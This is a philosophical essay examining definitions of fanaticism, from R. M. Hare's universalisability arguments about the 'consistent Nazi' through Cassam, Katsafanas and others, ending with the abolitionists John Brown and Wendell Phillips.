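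As a prisoner of war, Hare had worked on the railway that the Japanese army built from Siam into Burma. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, he imagined being an interpreter who tries to persuade a Japanese camp commander not to send sick prisoners out to work. He could show the commander what the choice would do to the prisoners, but after that, he wrote, "I can only leave him to choose".

If pure fanatics are so rare, they can do little harm by themselves, but Hare thought that they did great harm by recruiting people who were not fanatics. They did this by leaving out facts, spreading falsehoods or stirring up emotions that keep people from imagining what the victims go through. His remedy was to teach people how moral reasoning works, so that they would notice the manipulation. This is a plausible account of how a few ideologues can lead a mass movement. It also means that a great persecution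 might involve very few fanatics in Hare's strict sense, which many people would find a strange use of the word.

Several philosophers thought that Hare had conceded too much. David Norton's *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) says that there is "no logical bar to anybody becoming a fanatic" on Hare's view. It traces this to his strict separation of the morality of interests, where universalising guides people when interests conflict, from the morality of ideals, where a person ought to do whatever his ideal requires. Oliveira, citing Robert Fullinwider (1977), makes a related complaint that universal prescriptivism seems to have no logical argument to discredit the consistent Nazi.

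John Granrose tried to supply what was missing with a social concept of morality. He argued that since racists have no rational counterargument to it, the case against them "wins by default". A critic replied that racists do have one. In one possible counterargument, a racist could agree that morality exists to serve society but deny that the people he hates belong to it. Granrose would then have to show that they do belong, and it is hard to see how he could do this without assuming that their interests count, which the racist denies.

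Oliveira proposes that the Nazi is inconsistent after all. If the Nazi may persecute people because of his ideals, then anti-Nazis may persecute him because of theirs. To accept this, he would have to become a relativist and think that opposed ideals can each be valid for the group that holds them, which no fanatic thinks. If he rejects it, he has to explain why his ideal is special by claiming that it is objectively true. Oliveira thinks the Nazi then has the burden of proving that there are objective moral facts, which Hare denied.

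This probably wouldn't trouble many fanatics, since most already believe their ideals are objectively true. The principle "persecute people whose ideals are actually wrong" is also universal. A Nazi who adopts it can say that anti-Nazis misapply it, and that he would deserve persecution if he were the one in error. Oliveira is right that the Nazi's position depends on there being moral facts, but so do the views of many people who aren't fanatics, including most religious believers. The fault in his position must therefore be more specific than a belief in objective values.

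### The revision of 1981

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to close the logical gap himself. LeBon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, sets out the argument in detail. Its central steps are roughly these:

1. To decide rationally what ought to happen, an agent must know the relevant facts, including how strongly each person affected prefers one outcome to another.
2. He can't fully know another person's preference unless he now has an equally strong preference about what should happen to him if he were in her exact position, with her wants. Hare calls this the principle of conditional reflection.
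3. Moral judgements apply whoever occupies which role, so the agent must turn this hypothetical preference into one about the real case.
4. He then has a preference matching that of everyone affected, and can sincerely say that something ought to happen only if he prefers it on balance.

The result is preference utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by their strength. An ideal counts as one more preference, and its moral weight depends on how many people hold it and how strongly. Someone who lets his own ideal override other people's stronger preferences is guilty of a kind of egoism.

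The pure fanatic therefore has two options. He can admit that his preference is too weak to outweigh his victims' preferences and give way, or he can claim that it is strong enough to outweigh them. Suppose a village has 1,000 people, ten of whom are Jewish, and that everyone's wish to stay alive has a strength of 100. Consider three possibilities:

- One Nazi wants the village to have no Jews, with a strength of 120. This is more than his wish to live, so he would accept his own death and pass the reversal test. But the ten people he wants to kill have wishes adding up to 10 × 100 = 1,000, so he must give way.
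- The same Nazi's wish has a strength of 1,500. If nobody else's preferences are affected, killing the ten people is now right according to Hare's theory. The Nazi is no longer rejecting utilitarianism, because it supports him.
- There is no Nazi, but each of the other 990 villagers has a mild preference, with a strength of 2, for a village without Jews. Together these come to 990 × 2 = 1,980, which is again more than 1,000.

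The first case shows how the criterion changed between the two books. In the 1963 book, it was enough for the Nazi to accept his own death. In the 1981 book, this proves only that his ideal matters more to him than one life, so he may still have to give way when several people would die.

Hare thought that the second case was possible in theory but very unlikely in practice. He may well have been right, but the third case doesn't require extraordinary feelings. A preference of any strength above about 1.01, roughly a hundredth of a victim's wish to live, would be enough. None of these villagers would die for so weak a preference, so Hare's 1963 account would require each of them to withdraw the judgement that Jews ought to be killed, whereas his 1981 account requires them all to accept it if they do the calculation correctly.

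C. L. Ten's *Mill on liberty* (1980) makes a similar objection to utilitarian arguments for toleration. In some real situations, the result of a neutral calculation depends entirely on "the intensity of feelings and the way the numbers swing", which cannot satisfy anyone concerned about a minority facing a hostile majority. Ten thinks utilitarians who are sure the calculation will favour toleration are sure because they are liberals underneath.

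One of Hare's possible replies is that the calculation leaves out the grief of friends and the fear that other minorities would feel. Oliveira suggests adding the preferences of everyone in the world whom the killing affects indirectly. This would often change the answer, but it could also strengthen the case for the killing if many outsiders hated Jews too.

Another reply is to ignore preferences that depend on mistakes, since bigots usually believe many false things. Oliveira thinks that perhaps only the preferences of pure fanatics should count, though he notes that Hare doesn't make this clear. A more radical reply would count only people's preferences about their own experiences, which would exclude anyone's wish for a village without Jews. But Hare wrote that "a full account of the matter would assign weight to all preferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that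 such choices are awkward for a theory that is supposed to follow from the logic of moral words alone.

Hare's best practical defence is his distinction between two levels of moral thinking. In ordinary life people should follow simple rules, such as never killing the innocent, because they are too biased and ignorant to calculate well case by case. Thomas Nagel, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, agreed with this much, and thought Hare's utilitarianism was very unlikely to justify obvious atrocities in practice. So the villagers should have been brought up never to do the calculation. This protects the ten people, but it gives an odd explanation of why killing them would be wrong, since their safety depends on facts about human bias that might have been different.

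### Whether Hare smuggled in a moral principle

Nagel doubted that the argument worked. He imagined a libertarian who opposes taxing people to support poor single mothers, and who believes the tax would be wrong even if he were such a mother or her child. A socialist who favours taxing the rich favours it no matter who the rich are. Both universalise their judgements, yet they disagree about how much property, equality and people's preferences matter. Nagel concluded that adding up preferences is one moral method among several, and that Hare had "smuggled a moral intuition" into his analysis of language.

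In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare insisted that universalisability was only a logical thesis. *Kant and the Sincere Fanatic* (1978) quotes his warning that otherwise critics would accuse him of smuggling in a moral principle "disguised as a logical doctrine". In 1981 he tried to get much more out of the logic, and Nagel made that accusation.

Nagel's objection seems right, and it means that Hare's argument does not rule out the Nazi's position. The Nazi can imagine every victim's suffering, agree that he would hate it in their place, and still deny that the number and strength of people's wishes settle what ought to happen. It is more natural to say that he understands "ought" and has appalling moral views than to say, as Hare would, that he has failed to understand what the word means.

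*Kant and the Sincere Fanatic* suggests a different moral principle that could help. Hare took the idea of universal judgements from Kant, but the paper observes that English Kantians like him avoided the more speculative parts of Kant's ethics, including the idea that people are ends in themselves. According to Kant, a person must never treat anyone, including himself, merely as a means. On this principle, the Nazi's willingness to die doesn't excuse him, because he would only be adding himself to the people he treats merely as means to his ideal society. The principle explains better than Hare's arithmetic why it is wrong to kill even one person for an ideal. But it is a substantive moral principle, so the Nazi can reject it without misusing any word.

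### Whether ideals and interests can be separated

Both versions of Hare's theory start from a questionable distinction between interests and ideals. Berki (1974), in *Interests and Moral Ideals*, considers the distinction rigid and untenable, and concludes that we can tell the liberal from the fanatic only by what each of them values.

Some desires can be described as either interests or ideals. Suppose an Orthodox Jew needs to keep the Sabbath for his life to go well, but only because he believes God commands it. If a factory owner makes him work on Saturdays, we could say that the owner has overridden one of his interests or one of his ideals. Hare counts the freedom to pursue ideals as an interest, which gives the worker a claim without making anyone judge his religion. But a Nazi can then claim the same interest in being free to pursue his own ideal.

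Hare could answer that every ideal gets the same freedom, up to the point where pursuing it damages other people's interests. The worker can keep the Sabbath without harming anyone very much, but the Nazi has to kill people to get what he wants. This is sensible, but it requires a view about which losses are serious, and people's ideals influence that view. A missionary who thinks unbelievers go to hell may sincerely believe that forcing them to convert protects their most important interest.

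In *Moral Thinking* this problem partly disappears, because Hare treats both ideals and interests as preferences and nobody needs to sort them. But this makes the village example possible, since the bigots' wish to be rid of their neighbours then differs from the neighbours' wish to live only in strength. Hare needs the distinction between ideals and interests to protect the neighbours, but if Berki is right, he can't draw it without relying on substantive values.

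### Dying for other people's rights

Someone who dies defending other people's rights also seems to place an ideal above interests. A lawyer in a dictatorship might keep representing political prisoners after the police threaten to kill her. If they then kill her, she has given up her strongest interest, her life, for the sake of justice. She would be a fanatic if placing any ideal above any interest were enough to make someone one.

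Under Hare's distinction between the liberal and the fanatic, she isn't a fanatic, because she sacrificed her own interests for an ideal meant to protect the prisoners' interests. Hare's liberal has the ideal of a society that gives equal consideration to everyone's interests, so someone can die for it without ranking anything above the interests of other people.

But people can also defend rights in a way that disregards interests. Oliveira points to a passage in *Freedom and Reason* about why contracts should be sacred. One person might enforce them strictly because everyone would lose far more if they became unreliable. Another might enforce them because justice requires it "though the heavens fall". Both might go to prison to uphold the same contract, but only the second would enforce it knowing it would ruin a whole town and benefit nobody. He is a pure fanatic in the 1963 sense if he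 sincerely accepts that he should be ruined too if he lived there.

This verdict may be acceptable for contracts, but it is less acceptable for a man who refuses to torture a prisoner even though 50 people will die in an explosion. Suppose he sincerely says that he would want nobody to torture the prisoner even if he himself were one of the 50. He has then placed an ideal above other people's lives and passed the reversal test. By Hare's 1963 criterion, he seems as much a fanatic as the Nazi.

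Hare's later theory can excuse a man who refuses to torture if his refusal comes from a rule that is good for people to have, since a general revulsion against torture probably saves more lives than it loses. If he says he would refuse even if the rule did more harm than good, Hare has to call him a fanatic or admit that some ideals may override people's interests. A Kantian would distinguish him from the Nazi by pointing out that he refuses to use anyone as a means, while the Nazi kills people to get the society he wants.

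## Claiming a right to suppress opposition

The man who refuses to torture, whatever the cost, can keep refusing while letting the families of the 50 people publish what they think of him. Many people who hesitate to call him a fanatic would hesitate much less if he also thought he was entitled to imprison anyone who argued for torture.

### Feeling, force, entitlement and suppression

When people call fanatics intolerant, they can mean four things: that fanatics have intolerant feelings, that they are ready to use force, that they believe they have a right to use it, or that they actually suppress their opponents. These often go together, but each can occur without the other three:

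- *Intolerant feeling.* A devout man can't hear his neighbour joke about religion without wanting to shut him up. He is ashamed of this, thinks the neighbour has every right to joke, and would never act on the wish.
- *Readiness to use force.* A thug would break up any political meeting for money. He has nothing against the speakers and knows he has no right to hurt them, and so far nobody has hired him.
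- *Claimed entitlement.* A judge believes that an old blasphemy law gives him the right to imprison atheists. He likes the atheists in his town and could never bring himself to jail one, so he dismisses every case.
- *Actual suppression.* A postal clerk throws away copies of a banned newspaper because he is afraid of losing his job. He agrees with the newspaper, thinks the ban is wrong and wouldn't hurt anyone.

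None of these men is clearly a fanatic. In his paper on group fanaticism, Katsafanas argues similarly that neither violence nor intolerance is enough to make a group fanatical. Nelson Mandela co-founded an armed branch of the African National Congress, which attacked government installations and considered a guerrilla war, but many people see its actions as rational. Other groups don't tolerate hate speech or climate change denial, and they don't seem fanatical either.

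Claiming a right to silence people matters because it affects what would make someone stop. The thug stops when nobody pays him, and the clerk stops when he finds another job. Someone who believes he has the right needs neither a reward nor a threat to keep going, and his belief gives him a justification if his conscience troubles him. He may also take offence when people deny that right. The online discussion of *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a ruler who believed he had an intimate connection with Heaven and treated anyone who didn't recognise his right to world power as an enemy. A reply distinguishes fanatics from "pure conquerors", who would in principle be open to reflection. This ruler is hard to classify because he was a conqueror who believed Heaven supported him.

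### Cassam's definition

Quassim Cassam's definition, which Katsafanas quotes from his book on extremism, has five parts. Fanatics:

1. have unwarranted contempt for other people's ideals and interests;
2. are willing to trample on these in pursuit of their own perverted ideals;
3. impose their ideals on others, "by force if necessary";
4. won't think critically about their ideals, because they regard them as indubitable;
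5. are willing to sacrifice themselves and others for their ideals.

The contempt has to be unwarranted because some ideals, such as racist ones, deserve contempt. In *Fanaticism: For and Against* (2022), Cassam adds that nobody has a moral duty to respect a slave owner's interest in keeping slaves. The fifth part separates the fanatic from the bully, who tramples on other people but won't give up anything himself.

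Cassam's definition covers contempt, force and actual imposition, but it doesn't require a fanatic to claim a right to suppress opposition. A revolutionary might despise the ruling class, be certain of his perverted ideal, and murder an official to help impose it, while believing that nobody has the right to kill and that he deserves to hang for it. He could meet all five of Cassam's conditions. He seems to be a fanatic, so claiming such a right is probably not necessary for fanaticism.

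In *Fanaticism: For and Against*, Cassam gives a slightly different account, which he calls a description of a mindset rather than a definition. It leaves out imposing ideals by force and adds that fanatics are "pathologically uncompromising". He takes this idea from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime. A principled person refuses rotten compromises but will accept others, especially for peace. A fanatic sees every compromise as rotten. Cassam thinks this explains why fanatics are often violent, since they would rather die than compromise.

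This seems too strong. Cassam considers the Nazis fanatics, but in 1939 they signed a pact with the Soviet Union, whose communism they had always denounced. He could reply with another of Margalit's distinctions. A compromise in the weak sense is any workable agreement, while a compromise in the full sense also recognises the other side's point of view as legitimate. The Nazis compromised with Stalin only in the weak sense, and invaded his country less than two years later. If fanatics refuse only to recognise their opponents' point of view as legitimate, then signing a treaty is only weak evidence that someone is not a fanatic.

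The words "unwarranted" and "perverted" build moral judgements into Cassam's account. Katsafanas objected that calling only one of two psychologically identical people a fanatic adds nothing to the observation that his goal is bad. Peels (2022), in *Normativity in analysing extremism and fundamentalism*, raises a practical difficulty. Researchers can use a questionnaire to find out whether people consider an ideal perverted, but not whether it *is* perverted. Peels suggests that they could state in advance what they will count as perverted. Readers would then know the researchers' moral assumptions, though they might still reject them.

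Peels also reports Cassam's argument that, without moral terms, it may be impossible to distinguish extremism from extreme but benign movements such as Martin Luther King's civil rights movement. This doesn't answer Katsafanas, because he distinguishes such movements from fanatical ones by their members' psychology. Cassam comes closer to a reply when he argues that an agent's attitude to an ideal can depend on its content. Nobody can be a Nazi and oppose trampling on other people, because Nazism requires it, but many ideals don't settle how their followers should treat opponents. A vegetarian can try to persuade butchers or burn down their shops while holding the same ideal of not eating meat.

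### How disagreement becomes a threat

Katsafanas looks for the source of intolerance in how the fanatic relates to his own values. On his account, a person is fanatical to the extent that he has four features:

1. *Sacred values*: he holds at least one value that he won't trade for ordinary values or give up in response to arguments.
2. *Fragility of the self*: he needs to treat this value as sacred in order to preserve his identity.
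3. *Fragility of the value*: he thinks the value's sacred status is under threat when people don't widely accept it.
4. *Group identity*: he identifies with a group whose members share a commitment to the value.

Most people's identities depend on their commitments, and this isn't a fault. A fanatic differs in that he can't bear to see his commitment as optional. Katsafanas values philosophy but can imagine living without it. Likewise, a devoted environmentalist can admit that it makes equally good sense for someone else to devote her life to ending poverty. A fanatical environmentalist can't admit this, because he would then have to accept that his own life might reasonably have gone another way.

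Suppose a man belongs to a sect that holds a certain book sacred, and a schoolteacher tells her class that she doesn't believe God wrote it. If the man has all four features, he may reason as follows:

1. The book's standing depends on people accepting it, so the teacher has damaged it.
2. The sect is a community of people committed to the book, so she has attacked the sect.
3. He can't understand himself apart from the book and the sect, so she has attacked him.
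4. He must defend himself, so he tries to silence her.

The teacher has only said what she believes, but the man feels that she started a fight. This would also explain why fanatics claim a right to suppress opposition, because nearly everyone thinks they have a right to defend themselves.

However, people who feel threatened don't always attack. The whole sect might move to a remote valley where nobody will contradict them. Katsafanas allows for this. He says the links between the features aren't necessary, and that people who have all four to a high degree are *disposed* to violent intolerance. But it is unclear whether he thinks intolerance is part of fanaticism or a result of it. In his later paper, he says that the man who needs everyone to acknowledge his lover's superiority isn't yet a fanatic, partly because he doesn't try to eliminate dissent. If trying to eliminate dissent is necessary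 for fanaticism, the people in the valley aren't fanatics. If it is only a typical result, they may be fanatics who avoid the people they would want to silence.

Katsafanas says that fragile people differ from merely devoted ones mainly in having an unwarranted, exaggerated sense of threat. To apply this test, we must distinguish a threat to a goal's success from a threat to its worth. A campaigner for a dying language is right to be alarmed when parents stop speaking it to their children, because the language can't survive without speakers. But she would be mistaken to think that the language is worth less because her neighbours don't care about it. Political goals nearly always need other people's cooperation, so opponents often do threaten their success. Someone who fears his opponents may therefore be judging his chances correctly, and we have to find out whether he thinks they threaten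 his goal's success or its worth.

### Breivik and the evidence on threat

Katsafanas uses Anders Breivik to illustrate the fanatic's sense of threat. According to Katsafanas, Breivik regarded traditional nationalist values as sacred, and his manifesto described many supposed threats to them. Breivik bombed government offices in Oslo and then shot people at a youth camp run by the governing Labour Party. Although his manifesto warned about Muslims, most of the people he killed were young Norwegians at the camp. Katsafanas's account can explain this, because compatriots who reject the nation's supposed values seem to the fanatic to be undermining them from within.

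But a simpler explanation would be that Breivik believed Muslims were taking over Europe and the Labour Party was helping them. Someone with this false belief would fear that his opponents will destroy what he values, even if he didn't think their disagreement made it less valuable. A long manifesto about enemies fits both explanations. It would be more revealing to know whether Breivik also felt threatened by people who rejected nationalism but had no power to affect Norway. If he did, that would support Katsafanas.

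Psychological research supports the connection between threat and extremism better than it supports Katsafanas's explanation of that connection. He cites a 2018 study of radicalisation by Jensen and colleagues to show that fanatics tend to see their communities as facing "intense trouble, difficulty, or danger". He also cites a study of Muslim youth in the Netherlands by Doosje and colleagues (2013), whose title lists personal uncertainty, perceived injustice and perceived group threat as determinants of radicalisation. But a young man can think his group is in danger because of discrimination or police raids, which are quite different from mere disagreement.

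The experiments in *Discordant knowing* come closer to what Katsafanas needs, because they were about disagreement. Across nine studies with 3,277 participants, signs of fanaticism increased, including aggression, determined ignorance and interest in joining extreme groups. Further analyses indicated that a sense of threat produced the effect, which fits the sequence from disagreement to threat to hostility. But these participants thought *most* people opposed them, whereas Katsafanas's fanatic can feel threatened by a single schoolteacher. Someone can also become more aggressive without coming to believe he has a right to silence the other side.

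The research on humiliation that Moskalenko and Kruglanski rely on suggests that disagreement may not be essential. Webber and colleagues (2018) surveyed captured Islamic militants in the Philippines and Tamil separatist fighters in Sri Lanka, and also ran experiments in which a loss of significance strengthened people's extreme beliefs but not their moderate ones. The survey respondents had actually fought, but the surveys are correlational and capture is itself humiliating, so they can't establish whether humiliation or extremism came first. The experiments don't have this problem, but their participants were ordinary Americans. If humiliation has the same effect as disagreement, people may become hostile because they feel small, regardless of whether their values lose standing. Researchers could test this by comparing how people react to respectful disagreement and to an insult from an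 ally.

### What the fanatic is afraid of

Several philosophers agree with Katsafanas that fanatics perceive a threat but describe the threat differently. Ruth Rebecca Tietjen thinks fanatics fear fragility. As Katsafanas summarises her view, everyone's values are fragile in some sense, since we might abandon them or fail to realise them, and other people might ignore them. Most of us can live with this, but the fanatic tries to eliminate this fragility, which he could do only by controlling what everyone, including himself, thinks.

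This fits the definition in Tietjen's *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities* (2023), which describes fanaticism as devotion to a sacred value that defines the person's social identity and demands universal recognition, together with hostility towards people who dissent from his group's values. The fanatic can direct this hostility at outsiders, members of his own group or himself. If he doubts, he may punish himself as harshly as he would punish a heretic. Tietjen's chapter *On the Social Constitution of Fanatical Feelings* adds that dissenters threaten the group's self-esteem as well as the object of its devotion. This might help explain why a group can react violently even to a joke that makes no argument against its beliefs.

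Thomas Szanto distinguishes fanaticism from hatred by its focus on a threat. An emotion's formal object is the feature that it attributes to its target. The formal object of fear, for example, is danger. In a passage that Katsafanas quotes, Szanto says that the formal object of fanaticism is the threat to a sacred value from people who harm, question or reject it. Fanatics may also think that these people are evil, but that isn't what makes their attitude fanatical. The two attitudes can be hard for an observer to tell apart. In 1428 church officials dug up and burned the body of the theologian John Wycliffe, who had died more than 40 years earlier. His teaching was still attracting followers, so the officials may have been responding to a threat, but they may also just have hated him.

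Tanesini (2025), in *Affective polarization, wholeheartedness, and fanaticism*, argues that the fanatic commits himself wholeheartedly to values he believes are at risk of becoming unintelligible. He chooses them because of his emotions or other people's moral testimony, not after reflection. Rejecting a value is different from finding it unintelligible. For example, an aristocrat who challenges a man to a duel can understand an opponent who says that duelling is barbaric. But if nobody around him knows what it means to defend one's honour, they will think he is joking or ill, and he can no longer live by that value, however committed he is to it.

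These accounts differ on whom a fanatic should fear most. A heretic who spends years arguing against a doctrine is clearly a threat in Szanto's sense. But he also keeps the doctrine intelligible, because he understands it and expects his readers to understand it. If Tanesini is right, believers might be more afraid of a generation that finds the dispute boring. Fanatics do persecute heretics, which is some evidence for Szanto, but they may do so only because heretics are easier to identify than people who have lost interest.

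Tanesini also rejects Katsafanas's claim that fanaticism is necessarily a rational failing or a moral pathology. She thinks that it often has these faults because emotions spread by contagion between polarised groups, and such emotions tend not to fit the facts. But some values really are at risk. If a government sends a people's children to boarding schools that forbid their language, the parents' rites may soon mean nothing to the children, and parents who fear this aren't exaggerating the threat. On Katsafanas's account, this counts against calling the parents fanatics, while on Tanesini's they might be fanatics who have made no mistake. Whether they may use force against the schools is a separate question on either account.

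### The resigned believer, the lone fanatic and the calm censor

Suppose an old man in exile believes that God appointed his country's former king. He thinks republicans have no right to publish their opinions, but he is sure they have won for good, so he spends his days playing chess. He claims a right to suppress them but never expects anyone to exercise it. By the definition in Cassam's book, he isn't a fanatic, because he doesn't impose his ideal on anyone. The description of the mindset may still fit him, since it requires only that he be willing to trample on others.

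Knowing why he does nothing would help to decide whether he is a fanatic. If he would gladly sign arrest warrants as soon as the king returned, only his lack of power makes him harmless. He would then differ from the fanatics in Katsafanas's earlier description, who continue despite poor odds, but he would be just as dangerous in office. Alternatively, he may have come to think that the king's right is no less sacred because people deny it, and so have lost any wish to punish them. He would then be a true believer without the fragility that Katsafanas considers essential to fanaticism. Nobody could tell from his behavior which was true until the king returned.

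Lone fanatics are a problem for the group identity condition. Breivik planned and carried out his attacks alone. He claimed to belong to a revived order of Knights Templar, but the police found no evidence that it existed. Katsafanas could say that Breivik still identified with nationalists in general, or at least with an imaginary group. This is plausible for Breivik, but if imaginary groups count, almost any isolated person could meet the condition.

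A man might believe that a certain forest is sacred, know that nobody agrees with him, and set traps for people who walk there. He sees each walker's indifference as an insult to the forest and to himself. He has a sacred value and both kinds of fragility, and he injures people because of them. Katsafanas says that a group orientation is essential because the fanatic's identity depends on a value that defines a group. But this man bases his identity on his value without belonging to a group. Groups may make fanaticism more common and help it last, since most people would find it hard to stay so certain alone. That is a good reason to study groups, but not to make membership of one a necessary condition. On Katsafanas's later, graded account, this man can be a fanatic who scores low on one feature.

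An official who closes newspapers calmly is a harder case. He doesn't fear or hate his opponents. He thinks his party's programme is correct whether or not anyone accepts it, and he silences critics because they slow it down. His sense of who he is doesn't depend on the party. He claims a right to suppress opposition and acts on it every day, but he has neither kind of fragility.

The official might also lack a fanatic's emotional zeal. Cassam uses the senior Nazi Reinhard Heydrich as a standard example of a fanatic. Peels replies that Heydrich was an ideological, cruel and merciless extremist, but was cold and seems to have lacked this zeal. Cassam can count a cold man as a fanatic more easily than Katsafanas can, because contempt needn't be passionate. Cassam says he doesn't regard fanaticism as a form of psychological fragility, although he doesn't discuss Katsafanas's account further.

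Katsafanas could reply that the official may see dissent as a threat without fearing it, as an engineer sees a leak. But this official sees a threat only to the programme's success, not to its worth. Katsafanas would do better to accept that the official isn't a fanatic and call him an authoritarian. "Fanatic" would then describe a particular kind of person, as Katsafanas wants. But people who hope to use the concept to identify dangerous agents would miss one who may do more damage than the man in the forest, because he plans carefully and doesn't lose his temper.

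Frank Chouraqui's *Fanaticism as a Worldview* (2019) describes another way to become intolerant that doesn't depend on fragility. It defines fanaticism as the worldview that results from assuming that "consistency cannot accommodate moderation". The fanatic thinks if a principle is true, he must act on it without exception, so any restraint looks like hypocrisy or weakness. He also treats every different view as either confirming his own or opposing it. If someone asks him not to use violence, he demands a reason that follows from his own principles, and there may not be one. The official could reason like this without any anxiety about himself. However, a mathematician also thinks a theorem is either true or false, and she doesn't imprison colleagues who get it wrong. Someone who values consistency will become violent only if his principles permit violence or leave nothing to restrain it.

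### When suppression isn't fanatical

Claiming a right to use force is not enough to make an agent fanatical, since every judge who believes in the law claims that right. Every state suppresses some people's plans by force. It arrests burglars, collects taxes from people who would rather not pay, and stops parents from killing their children, even if they sincerely believe, as Charles Freeman did, that God has commanded it.

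Hare's liberal may promote his ideals but may not "force his own ideals down the throats of other people", a phrase Cassam quotes. The state can stop Freeman without breaking this rule, because it is protecting his daughter, but the rule can't settle every case. For example, a ban on loud religious processions protects people who want to sleep, but the worshippers may say the city has put its ideal of a quiet night above their freedom.

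One possible test is whether the state can justify its use of force to the people it coerces. A burglar usually wants the police to protect his belongings, so he has a reason to accept the law that puts him in prison. But if justification requires actual agreement, Breivik could veto the law against murder. If it requires only that a reasonable person would agree, somebody has to decide who is reasonable, and an inquisitor can say that any reasonable heretic would agree to be punished. The test can still identify an official who doesn't think he owes his victims a reason, or who gives one he would never accept from them.

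Another test is whether the force is proportionate. According to Peels, Cassam's book describes extremists as using violence that serves an unjust cause, has viable alternatives, is disproportionate, or is directed at innocent people. People who disagree about the cause can often still agree about whether there were alternatives. Suppose a city could end a noisy protest outside a hospital by moving the protesters to the next street, but instead sends them all to prison for ten years. Even people who dislike the protest can see that the punishment has little to do with noise. But as with the saboteurs, someone can use no more force than his goal requires and still be a fanatic.

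The most useful test is probably whether the agent leaves other people able to show that he is wrong. A state that imprisons burglars can still let anyone argue that its burglary laws are unjust, publish evidence of wrongful convictions, and vote for a party that would change the law. If it also imprisons its critics, it is much less likely to discover its mistakes. We can check whether a state allows such opposition without deciding whether its laws are good. The calm official fails this test, although Katsafanas's account does not count him as a fanatic. The man in exile also fails it if he would sign the warrants.

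Openness to correction comes in degrees, and some decent states restrict it. Germany bans Nazi symbols and allows its Constitutional Court to ban parties that try to abolish democracy. A defender might point out that people can still criticise these laws in public and challenge them in court. This makes the laws easier to distinguish from fanaticism, but it doesn't prove they are wise. Suppressing criticism also isn't enough to identify a fanatic, because a corrupt president may close newspapers only to hide what he has stolen.

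Cassam considers the objection that liberals are as certain of their ideals as fanatics are of theirs. He replies that liberals should be humble even about liberalism, and that someone can be convinced that reasonable people have different ends without thinking this is beyond doubt. This reply describes how liberals should think, so it doesn't answer the objection in the case of a liberal who refuses to hear criticism. Such a liberal could still pass the test if he supports institutions that allow his critics to outvote him, whatever he privately thinks of those critics.

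### Whether liberals reason like fanatics

In *Fanaticism and Liberalism* (2022), Chouraqui argues that liberal societies are bad at countering fanaticism because they share its "basic mechanism", the view that circumstances never justify changing how we apply our principles. He thinks people become fanatics in the full sense when they act on this view by rejecting moderation, and that this is more likely when social pressure polarises them.

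Chouraqui's example of moderation is a judge's treatment of a thief who stole bread for her starving children. Theft deserves punishment under the law, but the judge may be lenient because of the woman's situation. Chouraqui argues that nobody can derive the right amount of leniency from a principle, because moderation always depends on the particular case. Liberals, however, think a good political decision is one that people can justify to each other in public. Someone who demands that the judge apply the law can cite a principle that everyone knows. Without a comparable rule for how much leniency is right, the person who asks for it seems to be making an excuse. Chouraqui concludes that public debate favours extreme positions, especially in tense times, when people argue more and want clear answers.

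The last point is plausible, and it could explain why moderate politicians often sound evasive. But the example also counts against the charge, since liberal legal systems routinely let judges consider hardship when sentencing. Chouraqui could reply that a rule allowing leniency doesn't tell the judge how lenient to be. That is true, but liberals can still publicly justify giving judges some discretion, and let a higher court correct a judge who uses it badly.

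Chouraqui claims only that his argument makes his view plausible, and he acknowledges that its weaknesses will probably come from his assumptions about what liberalism is. Even if those assumptions are right, sharing the basic mechanism doesn't make liberals fanatics by his definition, because they may still act moderately. A liberal who spares the thief without being able to explain why has at most a gap in her theory. The charge is more serious for a liberal government that faces a violent movement and decides that its principles require it to silence all the movement's sympathisers. Its ministers might then refuse every appeal for restraint that couldn't be derived from those same principles.

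## Whether someone can be fanatical about a good cause

Philosophers disagree about whether the worth of a goal affects whether someone pursuing it is a fanatic. Ministers who silence a violent movement's sympathisers in the name of liberal principles, for example, may have a better cause than the movement does. They would not be fanatics under Cassam's definition, which requires a fanatic to have perverted ideals, but Battaly and Katsafanas leave the worth of the goal out of their criteria. The usual test case is the campaign against slavery, because hardly anyone now disputes its goal and some of the campaigners behaved in ways that people would readily call fanatical in a bad cause.

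### John Brown

John Brown (1800–1859) believed he had a duty to end American slavery, and said he was willing to die and to kill for it. In 1856 settlers in Kansas were fighting over whether to allow slavery there. One night Brown and a party that included several of his sons went to people's doors, pretending to be lost travellers. According to Katsafanas, they dragged men outside, questioned them about their support for slavery, and hacked five of them to death with swords. The killings are commonly known as the Pottawatomie massacre (The Integrity Project, *John Brown*).

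In 1859 John Brown led a raid on the federal armory at Harpers Ferry, Virginia. He hoped to start an uprising that would spread, overthrow the government and free the slaves. Katsafanas puts the number killed at 18. On the day Virginia hanged him that December, Brown passed his jailer a note saying that only blood would purge "the crimes of this guilty land".

Brown was wholeheartedly committed, had no doubts, and sacrificed himself and others, but these three conditions don't settle whether he was a fanatic, because Mandela also meets them. Katsafanas thinks there are indications that Brown was one, though he says his argument doesn't depend on it. Newspapers called Brown mad, deluded and crazed, and his mother and some of his children had mental illnesses. He answered "I do" when someone asked whether he considered himself an instrument of Providence.

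This evidence is weaker than it looks, because newspapers in a country divided over slavery were not neutral judges of an abolitionist's sanity, and we can infer little about Brown from his relatives' illnesses. His answer about Providence suggests a non-rational sanction, which is one of the Enlightenment conditions. But none of this shows fragility, which separates a fanatic from a devoted person on Katsafanas's own account. We would need to know whether Brown thought freedom was worth less because slaveholders denied its value.

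The questioning at Pottawatomie might suggest that Brown did, since he seems to have cared what his victims believed. But he may have seen supporters of slavery as a threat to his success, because they could help make Kansas a slave state. Tietjen's *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities* describes a defender of human rights who demands that everyone recognise them and is indignant when people violate them. She is so secure in her commitment that even horrible violations don't make her question her values or identity. Brown could have been as secure as she is and still have used violence. He is an easier case on Battaly's account, since he subordinated nearly everything to one goal, and she considers him a fanatic.

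### Perverted ideals

The journalist Charles Edward Russell gave an early version of the view that a good goal rules out fanaticism. *Wendell Phillips, a Great Soldier of the Common Good* (Russell, 1911) defended Phillips, an abolitionist orator whose bitterness had earned him a reputation as a reckless fanatic. Russell asked how a man could be a fanatic when he was dealing with a vital principle of human freedom, and what words could be too extreme for slavery.

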